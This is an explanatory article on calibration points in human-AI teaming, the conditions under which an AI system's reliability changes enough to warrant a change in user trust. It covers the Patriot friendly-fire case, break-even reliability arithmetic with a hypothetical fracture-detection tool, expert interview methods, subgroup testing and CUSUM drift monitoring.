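# Calibration points in human-AI teaming: designing for the moments when AI performance drops or improves

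## What a calibration point is

A *calibration point* is a moment or condition at which an AI system's performance drops or improves enough that the user's trust in it should change. A new type of camera can be one if the system handles its images badly, and an update that fixes the problem is another. Most systems are strong in some conditions and weak in others, and software updates keep changing which are which, so users have to decide task by task how far to rely on them. Designers look for calibration points because a user who knows them can rely on the system where it performs well and take over where it doesn't. The term comes from the study of human-AI teaming, the design of work that a person and an AI system do together. Much of the thinking in this field comes from older automation, including weapons, and the Patriot missile system is one of its cautionary cases.

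### The Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air and missile defence system with two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to intercept a nuclear salvo at the edge of space. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where the sky was more cluttered and the software was far more likely to mistake one object for another. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, warned in his early studies of the system against using the automatic mode on aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews to leave that mode off.

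In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to manage each engagement by hand. The Army was pleased with the result, and this led to what Hawley calls "unwarranted trust" in the automatic mode.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot system did well at the job crews had learned to trust it to do. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. In the F-18 case, by Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. The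 officer in charge ordered the launchers "to ready", meaning only that they should prepare, but a launcher fired because the batteries were in automatic mode.

Over-trust was one of several causes. The Defense Science Board first listed the very poor performance of the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft and the batteries' weak links to the rest of the air defence network. The third shortfall it listed was a largely automatic operating protocol, with crews trained to trust the software. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but the crews faced nine missile engagements amid some 41,000 friendly sorties. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) argues that the operators had the time and the means to examine the tracks and halt the shots, but failed to because their training had taught them not to question the system. Hawley is more protective of the crews and thought the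 officer in charge did not deserve the reprimand that an Army board recommended, but he also attributes the crews' trust to training and to what commanders encouraged.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory found that two of the Patriot system's eleven engagements, or 18%, were friendly-fire incidents. The Defense Science Board counted every occasion on which a Patriot radar might have observed a friendly aircraft, and estimated the opportunities for error in the millions. Both figures are fair, but they describe different tasks. An operator looking at a track labelled "missile" needs the 18% figure. Pre-war testing could not have supplied it. Razin and Alexander report a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights, and many of the wartime sorties had features that none of these contained.

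### Trust, reliance and reliability

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal when they are uncertain and have something to lose. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still uses this definition. Nobody can observe this attitude directly. *Reliance* is what the person does: accepting the system's output, checking it, overriding it or leaving the system to act.

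Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but the National Academies list other influences on reliance, including self-confidence, workload and the demands of the task. A clinician with forty patients waiting may accept a reading that she half doubts. This is why it helps to distinguish trust from reliance, and why *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) treats trust, reliance and the system's capabilities as separate variables.

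*Reliability* is the probability that the system does a given task correctly under given conditions. *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches the system's reliability in the situation at hand. Trust above that level is over-trust, and trust below it is under-trust. Over-trust can lead to what Lee and See call *misuse*, where people rely on automation when they should not, and under-trust can lead to *disuse*, where they reject automation that would have helped them.

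*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 papers and found no agreed meaning for "appropriate trust", the concept closest to calibrated trust. Some papers define it by the system's performance, some by whether the user's beliefs are justified, and some as a score computed from the user's decisions, which measures reliance even if the paper calls it trust.

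"Calibration" has a second meaning in machine learning. Researchers call a model calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that outputs given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. This *confidence calibration* is a property of the model, whereas calibrated trust is a property of the user's relation to it. Either can exist without the other, since a user may ignore accurate confidence scores, and an experienced user may have learned to discount inflated ones. They still affect each other, because a user who takes an inflated score at face value will over-trust the system. Mehrotra and colleagues note that the scores of machine-learning classifiers are not always well calibrated.

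### Where the term comes from, and a near neighbour

The term "calibration point" comes from McDermott and ten Brink's "Practical Guidance for Evaluating Calibrated Trust", published in the 2019 proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. As Mehrotra and colleagues describe it, the term classifies situations in which the automation excels or is degraded, so it covers more than failures like the Patriot's. In both kinds of situation, the system's performance can differ from what the user expects, which gives the user a chance to reconsider their trust in it. The idea still gets little attention. Only 14% of the papers in the review looked at the wider range of over-trust, under-trust and distrust to which calibration points belong.

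The review discusses calibration points side by side with *critical states*, a term from robotics. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, define a critical state as one in which it matters greatly which action the robot takes. A self-driving car on an empty highway can speed up a little, slow down a little or drift slightly to one side, and nothing much follows. If the car in front slams on its brakes, only braking will do. Formally, let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward that the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The state is critical when

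$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t,$$

that is, when the best of the $|A|$ available actions beats an action picked at random by more than a chosen threshold $t$.

This formula does not include reliability, so a car that brakes correctly every time goes through critical states all day without reaching a calibration point. The car does reach a calibration point when fog spoils its lane-keeping, even on an empty road where little is at stake for the moment. The dangerous situations are both critical states and calibration points.

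An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that people attend to the stakes without much prompting. They showed 72 participants a program that plays the video game Pong and asked in which of six game positions they would take control from it. Participants mostly chose the two positions where the ball was about to get past the paddle. Almost half of those who had already watched the program handle similar positions correctly would still have taken over. The groups were small, with the 72 people split across six conditions, and Pong is a simple game. Still, participants chose to intervene where an error would hurt, and evidence that an error was unlikely only partly deterred them. People can't work out where the system gets worse just from knowing how much is at stake.

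### The break-even rule

How large must a change in performance be before the user should act differently? Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, supply the quantities for an answer. They wanted software to detect misplaced trust and prompt the user to reconsider, and for this they defined three probabilities:

- $P_{auto}$, the probability that the system does a task successfully, which is its reliability;
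- $P_{trust}$, the user's estimate of $P_{auto}$;
- $P_{man}$, the probability that the user does the task successfully by hand.

This makes trust a plain estimate of a success rate, which is narrower than Lee and See's attitude but much easier to reason with. Strictly, a user over-trusts the system whenever $P_{trust} > P_{auto}$. But $P_{trust}$ is very hard to measure directly, so Okamura and Yamada brought in the user's own ability and worked with a narrower pair of conditions:

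$$\text{over-trust: } P_{trust} > P_{man} > P_{auto} \qquad \text{under-trust: } P_{trust} < P_{man} < P_{auto}$$

In the first case, the user believes the system is better at the task than they are when it is actually worse, and in the second, they believe it is worse when it is actually better. The user's belief is inferred from their behaviour, on the assumption that a user who hands over a task believes the system will do it better.

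Suppose that all errors are equally serious and that the user can only accept the system's answer as it stands or do the task alone. Accepting the answer succeeds with probability $P_{auto}$ and working alone with probability $P_{man}$, so accepting is better exactly when $P_{auto} > P_{man}$. The *break-even reliability*, at which the two options do equally well, is therefore the user's own success rate. A change in the system's reliability changes the better choice only if reliability crosses $P_{man}$.

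Some large changes fail this test. When a system's accuracy falls from 99% to 90%, it makes ten times as many errors, yet a user who is right 85% of the time should still follow it. Her trust should fall to match the system's reliability, but as long as she has only the two options, she should act as she did before.

In Okamura and Yamada's own experiment, a change in the weather does cross the threshold, making the drone less accurate than people. Participants in a drone simulator inspected road images for potholes, either by eye or by leaving the job to the drone. The drone's automatic inspection was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% of the time in a simulated thunderstorm. A separate group of 32 people, inspecting manually, was right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in the storm, so the threshold also dropped slightly. Choosing manual inspection in good weather therefore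 lost 5 percentage points of accuracy, while relying on the drone in the storm lost 29.

### A worked example

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI tool to flag fractures on X-rays. Its usual scanner produces 80% of the images and a portable one produces the other 20%. The tool is right on 94% of images from the usual scanner and 72% from the portable one, while a clinician working alone is right on 85% from either. Because the clinician's accuracy lies between the tool's two figures, the change of scanner is a calibration point at which the clinician should switch between following the tool and relying on their own judgment. Always following the tool gives 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 72 = 89.6% correct. Following it only on images from the usual scanner gives 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 85 = 92.2%.

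Later the vendor updates the tool, and its figure for portable images rises to 91%.

| What the clinician does | Correct before the update | Correct after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows the tool | 85% | 85% |
| Always follows the tool | 89.6% | 93.4% |
| Follows it on the usual scanner only | 92.2% | 92.2% |

Before the update, a hospital that compared only the first two rows would correctly conclude that clinicians do better with the tool than without it, but it would lose 26 correct readings in every 1,000 by following the tool everywhere. After the update, the habit that used to be best, distrusting the tool on portable images, loses 12 correct readings in every 1,000. This loss is harder to notice because clinicians who keep the habit are exactly as accurate as they were the month before, so no new mistakes alert them that they could do better.

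The example also shows why confidence calibration is not enough on its own. If the tool had attached a confidence of 89.6% to every image before the update, its confidence would have exactly matched its accuracy across all the hospital's images. But the score would have been too low for one scanner and far too high for the other, so it would not have revealed the calibration point.

Here the clinician can decide whether to rely on the AI from a single fact, the type of scanner. Real conditions are often more complicated, and software can learn the switching rule from data. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes an indicator that uses an algorithm to learn from the context of each decision whether to trust the AI's contribution. On three datasets, it raised the reward, the score these algorithms learn from, by 10 to 38%.

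### Moving the threshold

The rule assumed that all errors cost the same. They may not: the tool's mistakes might be mostly missed fractures and the clinician's mostly false alarms, which a second look can put right. If the average error by the tool costs $k$ times as much as the average error by the clinician, following is better when $k(1 - P_{auto}) < 1 - P_{man}$, and the break-even reliability becomes

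$$1 - \frac{1 - P_{man}}{k}.$$

With $k = 2$, the invented clinician's threshold rises from 85% to 92.5%. The tool's accuracy is still above the threshold on the usual scanner, but its updated accuracy of 91% on portable images is now below it, so the clinician should keep reading those images without the tool. With $k = ½$, the threshold falls to 70%. The original 72% was already above that, so the clinician never needed to change behaviour when switching between scanners. A tool with the same accuracy can therefore have different calibration points, depending on how serious its errors are.

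The other assumption was that the user either follows the tool or works alone. Lee and See make a similar simplification, but concede that reliance is often a matter of degree. Suppose the clinician can also check the tool's answer, and that checking corrects 60% of its errors, wrongly overturns 2% of its correct answers, and takes time worth 3 percentage points of accuracy. There are then two thresholds instead of one. Above about 92% reliability, checking loses more than it gains, so she should follow the tool. Below about 74%, she does better alone. Between the two, she should check. On these figures, the update means she should switch from reading alone to checking on the portable scanner. She should also start checking on the usual scanner if reliability there drops from 94% to 90%, a change that would have made no difference under the single threshold.

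A change in reliability sometimes matters less than it seems to. The National Academies, quoting work by Chiou and Lee, observe that calibrating trust makes no difference when the performance of person and machine is highly correlated. If portable images were so poor that the clinician's accuracy also fell, say to 70%, the tool at 72% would still be more accurate and there would be no reason to switch. They add that relying on the weaker party can be sensible if it frees the person for something more important. On the portable scanner before the update, the benefit of that freed attention would have to at least make up for a loss of 13 percentage points in accuracy.

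$P_{man}$ varies from person to person. A specialist who is right on 96% of images has no reason to follow the invented tool on either scanner, and a trainee who is right on 70% should follow it on both. Neither needs to switch when the portable scanner is used, but a colleague who is right on 85% does. A warning designed for the average clinician would therefore suit some of its readers badly.

So far the three probabilities have been treated as known, but in practice someone has to estimate them from different kinds of evidence. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for calibrating trust while a system is running, reports trouble with this step. The testbed acts on the gap between an estimate of the user's trust and a separate estimate of the system's trustworthiness. The same threshold was strict in one context and permissive in another because the typical size of the gap varied.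 Choosing a starting value is also difficult. An estimator needs one before it has any evidence from the situation at hand, and benchmark performance is the obvious candidate. In the invented hospital, a benchmark of images from the usual scanner would start the estimate at 94%, which is 22 points too high for the portable scanner.

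## Finding calibration points by interviewing the people who do the work

The invented hospital will test its tool separately on portable images only if somebody already suspects the portable scanner matters. Before the tool exists, there are no errors to prompt that suspicion. But the people who read X-rays have years of experience with scanners and software, and they may already know which images to be careful with.

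Asking experts for a list of calibration points rarely works, because they find much of their skill hard to put into words. Researchers who study skilled work help them describe it using a family of interview and observation methods called *cognitive task analysis*. In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, Militello (2026) describes how she and her colleagues developed one of these methods, the *Knowledge Audit*, for the US Navy in the 1990s. Interviews at the time usually focused on a single difficult incident, took up to two hours and needed a practised interviewer. The Knowledge Audit instead used short questions, each meant to bring out a brief, concrete example of expertise, such as spotting an anomaly or making up for the limitations of equipment.

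Militello tested the Knowledge Audit and two companion methods with 23 psychology graduate students, who interviewed firefighters and naval electronic warfare technicians. After a six-hour workshop, the students could gather material that experts in those jobs judged relevant and accurate. The students were collecting material for training courses, so the test does not show how well the method finds conditions in which a machine becomes unreliable.

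McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) adapted the Knowledge Audit for that purpose, among others, in their *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*. Most of them worked at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. McDermott later co-wrote the paper that introduced the term "calibration point".

### How the interview runs

McDermott and colleagues plan 90 minutes with each expert, 30 for introductory questions and 60 for the audit itself. They want at least three to five experts in every role, so that one or two people's experience doesn't skew the results. If a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager will all use the system, that means at least nine interviews. The experts should have done the job recently or have trained others to do it.

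The interviewer starts by describing the planned system. Most interviewees have never used anything like it, so they need enough detail to imagine working with it. For an Army planning tool, interviewers explained that the software would read a plan drawn on a digital map, simulate it, predict the outcome and point out new information that might affect the mission. McDermott and colleagues also advise interviewers to reassure people that the system won't replace them. This is considerate, and it probably also makes the answers more accurate, since people who fear for their jobs have a reason to dwell on what the system will get wrong.

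Next, the expert writes down the three to five main tasks of the job on a large sheet of paper and says which are hardest mentally. The interviewer uses the answers to shape later questions. For example, if predicting power outages is one of the hardest tasks, the interviewer can ask what an automated assistant should tell the expert while helping with it.

The interviewer then asks what people's current automation does, how they use it and where it falls short. McDermott and colleagues tell interviewers to listen for differences between how the automation is meant to be used and how people actually use it. These differences are valuable to designers because people who switch a program off for certain jobs have often found a calibration point, even if they don't think of it that way.

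In the last introductory step, the interviewer asks the expert to describe a difficult past incident, such as a time when communications were poor or the expert lacked the information to make a decision. The aim is to get a quick example and show the expert what sort of detail the interviewer wants, so this step takes minutes rather than the two hours the older method needed.

The interviewer spends the remaining hour on the themed questions, which fall into seven groups: past and future, the big picture, anomalies, noticing, self-monitoring, improvising, and "job smarts", meaning the unwritten knowledge people pick up on the job. The interviewer can ask them in any order and will rarely get through them all.

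If an expert has only an hour, McDermott and colleagues suggest shortening or dropping the discussion of the past incident and the questions about current automation. That is reasonable for a general study of teamwork, but a designer looking for calibration points would do better to cut questions about coordinating with teammates and keep the automation questions, because one of them is directly about unreliability.

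### Questions that surface calibration points

One question in the anomalies group is almost a direct request for calibration points. The interviewer asks whether the expert knows of conditions in which the system typically gives unreliable information. McDermott and colleagues give the example of communications that fail in a canyon. Such an answer is especially useful because people can recognise the condition before anything goes wrong, in this case by seeing the canyon ahead.

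Sometimes people have learned to recognize signs of trouble without identifying the condition that causes it. Another question is therefore about the nuances people pick up over time that tell them "things are heading south". These signs appear later than the condition itself, and a newcomer may miss them, but the interviewer can work backwards from them. If an operator says that the display starts to flicker before the readings go wrong, the interviewer can ask when it tends to flicker.

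In the self-monitoring group, the interviewer asks what would show that something is wrong with an automated partner's performance, intent or assumptions, for example that the situation has changed and the algorithms no longer apply. If asked this before the 2003 war, a Patriot crew member might have pointed out that the automatic protocol assumed heavy missile attacks, even without having seen that assumption fail.

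Other questions reveal calibration points less directly. McDermott and colleagues ask when the expert has been confused about what a system was doing, including which mode it was in. They also ask what would worry the expert if a new person took over the job, and the answers tend to be local knowledge that new software will also lack. Finally, they ask what people would want from a digital teammate, and tell interviewers to listen for wishes with a condition attached, such as "that would be great, as long as the automation can...", because the condition is a candidate calibration point.

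Experts tend to answer in generalities at first, so the interviewer has to keep asking about specific occasions. A comment like "It struggles in bad weather" is hard to test, but an account of one night when the AI lost track of something in heavy rain gives the designer a condition to reproduce.

### From notes to a candidate list

After the interviews, the team merges its notes into one document per expert and may send it to the expert for corrections. The team then *codes* the notes, marking each statement with the themes it bears on. McDermott and colleagues use ten themes, including calibrated trust, predictability and *observability*, which is how well people can see what the system is doing and why. They limit each statement to two or three codes and keep the context needed to understand it. For example, "Yes, it takes into account the terrain" is useless on its own, so the coder keeps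 it with the question, which was about how the software calculates movement times. Having several people code the same notes catches more but takes longer.

The team then works through one theme at a time, groups similar statements and turns each group into a requirement or a *user story*, a short description of who wants what and why. In one story from the Army tool, a planner wants to know whether a GPS position comes from a military-grade or a commercial-grade source, to judge how likely the calculations are to be wrong.

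The GPS story may contain a calibration point, since the software's calculations may be worse with commercial-grade positions. But the story is framed as a request for something on the screen. A designer listing calibration points should record the condition behind the request, which here is the use of commercial-grade positions. The designer should also search all the themes. McDermott and colleagues filed this story under observability and noted only in passing that it also concerned calibrated trust, so a search of the trust statements alone could have missed it.

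A workable entry in the candidate list has seven fields:

- the condition, in words that a user would recognise at the time;
- the direction, worse or better;
- the expected level, for which one of the guide's general requirements offers three categories: people can rely on the system, should oversee it more closely, or shouldn't accept its performance;
- the signs by which a user could tell;
- the suspected cause;
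- the evidence, including which tool the expert was talking about and whether they saw the problem or only expect it;
- the measurement that would settle the matter.

The three categories match the choices in the earlier arithmetic, where a clinician could follow the tool, check its answer or read alone.

In the invented hospital, the designers interview the clinicians who read X-rays and the radiographers who take them, which makes at least six interviews for the two roles. The clinicians have no fracture tool yet, but they do use a program that sharpens images. When the interviewer asks whether it is ever unreliable, one of them replies: "Only with the portable scanner. It draws edges that aren't there, so I turn it off for those." Asked why, she says that patients are usually lying in bed and the picture comes out at an odd angle. A radiographer says much the same. The entry looks like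 this:

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Condition | The image comes from the portable scanner |
| Direction | Worse |
| Expected level | Closer oversight, or not acceptable |
| Signs | The scanner's name appears on the image |
| Suspected cause | Unusual angle, because the patient is lying down |
| Evidence | One clinician and one radiographer, both from experience with the sharpening program |
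| To settle it | Accuracy of the fracture tool and of clinicians on portable images |

This entry includes neither the tool's 72% nor the clinician's 85%, so the designers can't yet tell whether reliability falls below the break-even point. They should at least ask the clinician whether she also finds portable images harder to read. If she does, there may be no reason for her to switch.

### The audit in use: telescope scheduling for the Space Force

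*Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024) applied the audit to MACHINA, software that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes for the US Space Force. The telescopes track satellites and other objects in orbit. An operator gives MACHINA an objective, such as regular observation of one satellite, and the software turns it into requests to particular telescopes. MACHINA was still in beta, so its developers had time to act on what the operators said.

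The interviewees came from three groups: three user-developers who test new features, four members of a unit that watches for threats to satellites, and one operator from an existing network of deep-space telescopes. Fitzgerald and colleagues count eight people in their text but list only seven in their table. The interviewees' experience ranged from nine months to 40 years. Individual interviews lasted an hour, and the researchers interviewed the four members of the threat unit together. The deep-space group had only one interviewee, fewer than the guide's minimum.

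At least two researchers independently read each set of notes and picked out *cognitive requirements*, the mental work that operators and software have to manage between them. They found 22. All three researchers then sorted these by the source of trust each supports, and met to resolve disagreements. They adapted three of the sources (ability, benevolence and integrity) from a 1995 model of trust between people by Mayer and colleagues, and added task assignment from more recent work on human-machine teams.

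| Source of trust | What it means for software |
|---|---|
| Ability | It can do what the operator needs |
| Benevolence | It shares the operator's picture of the situation and supports joint thinking |
| Integrity | It performs as people expect |
| Task assignment | People are willing to hand the task over |

The published examples are mostly requests for features. Operators wanted to preview a schedule and play it forward, partly because the reasons for failed observations were often not obvious to them. They also wanted to know which objectives were behind a schedule. The group from the threat unit sketched a timeline on a whiteboard, with successful observations in green and missed ones in red, and a window showing the weather at each telescope.

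Some of these requests contain candidate calibration points, although Fitzgerald and colleagues did not set out to list them. One operator remarked that the current system "would be fooled if two objects changed places during an observation gap". As a calibration point, the condition would be a gap in the observations of objects near each other, and the direction would be worse performance. Fitzgerald and colleagues turned the remark into a need for tools that help people notice real manoeuvres in noisy data. The weather window similarly implies that a schedule becomes less dependable when clouds are on the way.

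Interviewers need to take more care when they ask about task assignment. The operators did not want MACHINA to set priorities, and Fitzgerald and colleagues explain that people may know about political events or changes in a commander's intentions that the software doesn't. This objection is about reliability. It suggests that MACHINA's priorities might be sound on an uneventful day but wrong after an event outside its data, which would be a calibration point. If the operators objected because they thought a human should make such decisions, no improvement in the software would answer the objection. An interviewer who hears "I'd never let it do that" should therefore ask why.

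The study also had a different goal from calibration. A feature that supports ability or integrity may make operators trust MACHINA more, but whether they *should* depends on how well it schedules, which the interviews could not measure. Fitzgerald and colleagues recommend going back to each group once MACHINA is in use to identify the system's failure points, so they evidently did not think the first round had found them all.

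### Borrowing other people's incidents: ELATE

Interviewees can describe only what they have seen or can imagine. Dorton and Stanley (2024), in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, address this limit by collecting incidents from elsewhere. They examined 67 cases in which people gained or lost trust in an AI system: eight from their own interviews, 29 from earlier studies and 30 from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm done by AI. For each case, they worked out what questions the developers could have asked themselves beforehand. They then merged duplicates, reducing the list from 101 questions to 53.

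Each item has a few open questions and at least one real example. Dorton and Stanley suggest that developers and users go through one group of items at a time, in sessions of 30 to 60 minutes at the start or end of each development cycle. For every item, the participants write down how it could apply to their own system and how they will know they have dealt with it.

ELATE is most useful for changes that occur after people have started using a system, which are hard to bring up in an interview about a system that doesn't exist yet. The full list, MITRE's *ELATE v1.2* (2024), has an item on software updates and gives the example of Tesla cars that began braking unexpectedly after an update removed their dependence on radar. Drone pilots interviewed for the same item said they would reset their trust after any update to the flight software. Another item concerns people who return to a system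 after a long break, some of whom had assumed that it had improved in the meantime. Other items cover moves to new surroundings, such as a firearms detector installed in a school that could not tell weapons from school supplies, and lost connections, which made Cruise's driverless cars stop and block roads.

In one of the items, users trusted a system too little. It watched for a rare target, and they thought it was broken because it never reported anything. It was working, but there had been nothing to find. A team that asked only about failures could easily miss a case like this, because the system hadn't failed.

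This is still thin evidence for the method. Dorton and Stanley do not claim to know how common each problem is, and they leave open how best to use their list. They also warn that developers can dismiss awkward questions as not applicable or answer them superficially. An ELATE session can add entries to the candidate list, but the evidence field should then name the system where the problem was observed, since nobody has observed it in the planned one.

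### Tools that nobody has used yet

The weakest part of an entry is the inference from the old tool's failures to the new tool's. Clinicians in the invented hospital know how the sharpening program goes wrong. A fracture tool trained mainly on ordinary images may well have the same trouble if the cause is the odd angle, but it may have none if the old program merely misreads the portable scanner's file format. The suspected cause therefore deserves its own field. Clinicians also cannot warn of failures that have no counterpart in their present tools, such as errors triggered by image details that human readers never notice.

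Militello reports that critics objected early on that cognitive task analysis relies on interviews about the past, which only help explain current operations. She responds by combining these interviews with other methods, including models of the work and repeated evaluation of design ideas. She led a nine-month project of this kind for the US Army, which wanted to know how many crew members its future, highly automated helicopters would need. The team concluded that complex attack and reconnaissance missions would still need a full crew, but that a smaller one would probably be enough for predictable missions such as resupply.

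So a study that began with today's pilots did identify conditions in which people could leave more to the automation and others in which they could leave less. These findings are still a forecast. Militello also concedes that the combined method takes a great deal of labour, and a hospital buying one piece of software is unlikely to do that much work.

The interview questions are also becoming outdated. The literature search behind MITRE's *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* dates from 2016–17, before language models were widely used. How well these models perform can depend on how a user words a request, so a team planning to use one would have to add questions about wording.

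### Asking where the system will do well

Calibration points include improvements in AI performance, but the interviews tend to focus on problems. The questions in the anomalies group are about failures and departures from the normal. Most of the incidents behind ELATE involve lost trust, partly because Dorton and Stanley took 30 of the 67 cases from a database that records only harm. A list of candidate calibration points built from these sources will mostly contain reasons to rely on the system less. Users who follow it may then under-trust the system in conditions where it outperforms them.

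Some extra questions could correct for this:

- When is your current tool at its best, and are there cases where you have stopped checking it?
- Can you remember a time when the tool was right and you were wrong?
- Which cases do you and your colleagues most often get wrong, and when are you at your worst?
- Has a tool that you distrusted ever become better, and how did you find out?
- What would it take for you to rely on the new system completely in the cases that worry you?

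The question about people's own mistakes follows from the break-even rule. If clinicians make more errors at the end of a night shift and the tool doesn't, the break-even reliability falls, and the tool becomes worth following on images where it wasn't before. Designers need to know about this even though the tool's performance hasn't changed.

The last question comes from Dorton and Stanley's interviews. They asked people to rate their trust before and after an incident, then asked those who had lost trust what would raise it to ten out of ten, and those who had gained trust what would lower it to zero or one. Asking every interviewee both questions would help identify the conditions that would raise or lower their trust.

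Answers about gained trust need checking too, because trust can rise for reasons other than accuracy. One user quoted in ELATE became more confident in an AI because it "consistently gives results that are imperfect". Consistency helps people learn what to expect, but it does not make the results better. The interviewer should find out what the person saw and whether they had any way of knowing that the system was right.

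The invented hospital's designers ask the clinician what it would take for her to rely on a fracture tool for portable images. She says the vendor would have to train it on plenty of them and show her the results. The designers add a second entry to their list, with an update as the condition and "better" as the direction. They leave the field for signs empty because a clinician can't tell from an X-ray that the software reading it has changed.

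## Finding calibration points in test results, live monitoring and model updates

The interviews gave the invented hospital's designers two candidate calibration points. They expect the fracture tool to do worse on portable images, and it might do better after a future update. Once they have a working tool, they can measure both. They also have to watch for changes that nobody predicted. Performance may differ between known conditions, such as places, types of equipment or groups of patients, and designers can find these differences by breaking down test results by condition. Performance may also decline gradually as the patients or machines around the system change, which engineers call *drift*. Designers detect drift by keeping a running score of errors. Finally, performance may jump overnight because the vendor has replaced the model, which designers can check by running the old and new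 versions on the same cases.

### Breaking test results down

Suppose the hospital tests the tool on 250 images in the usual mix of scanners, and the tool reads 224 of them correctly. The overall figure is above the clinician's 85%, but the figure for portable images is not:

| Images (invented) | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 224 of 250 | 89.6% | 85–93% |
| Usual scanner | 188 of 200 | 94% | 90–97% |
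| Portable scanner | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–83% |

The last column gives the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well. These intervals use Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small samples than the usual textbook one. The range for portable images is wide because there were only fifty of them, but all of it lies below 85%, so the tool very probably falls below the break-even reliability on these images.

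This conclusion assumes that the clinician's 85% is a known figure, perhaps from years of double-read images. If the only evidence is that she read 43 of the same 50 images correctly, her interval is about 74–93%, which overlaps the tool's. A better comparison then counts the images that only one of them got right. Say she alone was right on 11 and the tool alone on 4. Two equally good readers would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time, so the hospital would need more images before it could be confident that their accuracy differs.

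Confirming an improvement can take more testing than detecting a failure. Before the vendor's update, the tool's true accuracy on portable images was 13 points below the clinician's 85%. After the update it is 91%, only 6 points above. A result of 46 correct out of 50 gives an interval of 81–97%, which still includes 85%. With 182 correct out of 200, the interval is 86–94%, and the hospital can tell its clinicians that the tool now does better than they do. A hospital that tests every version on the same 50 images could therefore detect the original weakness but fail to confirm the fix.

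Deliberately collecting extra portable images is the most efficient way to get enough of them. Measuring an accuracy of about 72% to within 5 percentage points either way takes around 310 portable images. Only one image in five is portable, so a random sample would need about 1,550 images to include that many. If the hospital does oversample, it has to weight the results from the two scanners by their real proportions before quoting an overall figure.

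Breaking the results down further by age, sex, body part, time of day and radiographer increases the risk of finding false differences. If the tool is equally accurate in 20 independent subgroups, and the hospital tests each at the usual 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one false difference. The standard remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the interval for the portable scanner widens to roughly 51–87%, which includes the clinician's 85%. The same 36 out of 50 is therefore good evidence if the designers had the portable scanner on their list beforehand, but weak evidence if they found it by searching through 20 subgroups. This is a practical reason to do the interviews first. Designers can add any unexpected difference from the search to the candidate list and test it on fresh images.

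Results from small subgroups can also be falsely reassuring. Ten correct readings out of ten are consistent with a true accuracy as low as about 72%.

### Keeping a running score

A test describes the tool and the hospital on the day of testing, and the AI can get worse afterwards without any warning. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British discussion of software that reports X-rays without a radiologist, lists changes in patients, imaging hardware, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards as causes of this drift.

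A week of poor performance may also be due to chance. Factories have long dealt with this problem by using *control charts*, which plot a statistic over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends them for AI in hospitals. The designer tries to keep false alarms below a chosen rate and detect real changes as quickly as possible, but reducing false alarms always makes detection slower.

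One such chart, the *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart, adds up small pieces of evidence. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, it is better suited to detecting small, gradual shifts than methods that compare two windows of data.

To set up a CUSUM, the hospital chooses two error rates, one normal and one degraded. Here they are 6%, the tool's rate on the usual scanner, and 28%, its rate on portable images before the update. Each case whose true answer is known then scores points according to how much likelier the result would be if the tool had degraded:

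$$\text{error: } \ln\frac{0.28}{0.06} = +1.54 \qquad \text{correct: } \ln\frac{0.72}{0.94} = -0.27$$

The hospital adds the points to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. Without that floor, a good year would build up a large negative balance, and a later run of errors would have to cancel it before anyone noticed. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold, in this case 4. Eight invented cases show how it works:

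| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | error | correct | correct | correct | error | error | correct | error |
| Total | 1.54 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 2.27 | 3.81 | 3.54 | 5.08 |

Those errors came unusually close together. Once the tool has degraded, each case adds an average of 0.28 × 1.54 − 0.72 × 0.27, or about 0.24 points, so the total takes roughly 17 cases to reach the threshold of 4, by which time the tool will have made about five errors. While the tool is working normally, the total falls by an average of about 0.16 points per case and stays near zero, but a chance cluster of errors will still set off a false alarm about once in 700 cases. Raising the threshold to 6 makes false alarms about seven times rarer but lengthens the delay to about 25 cases.

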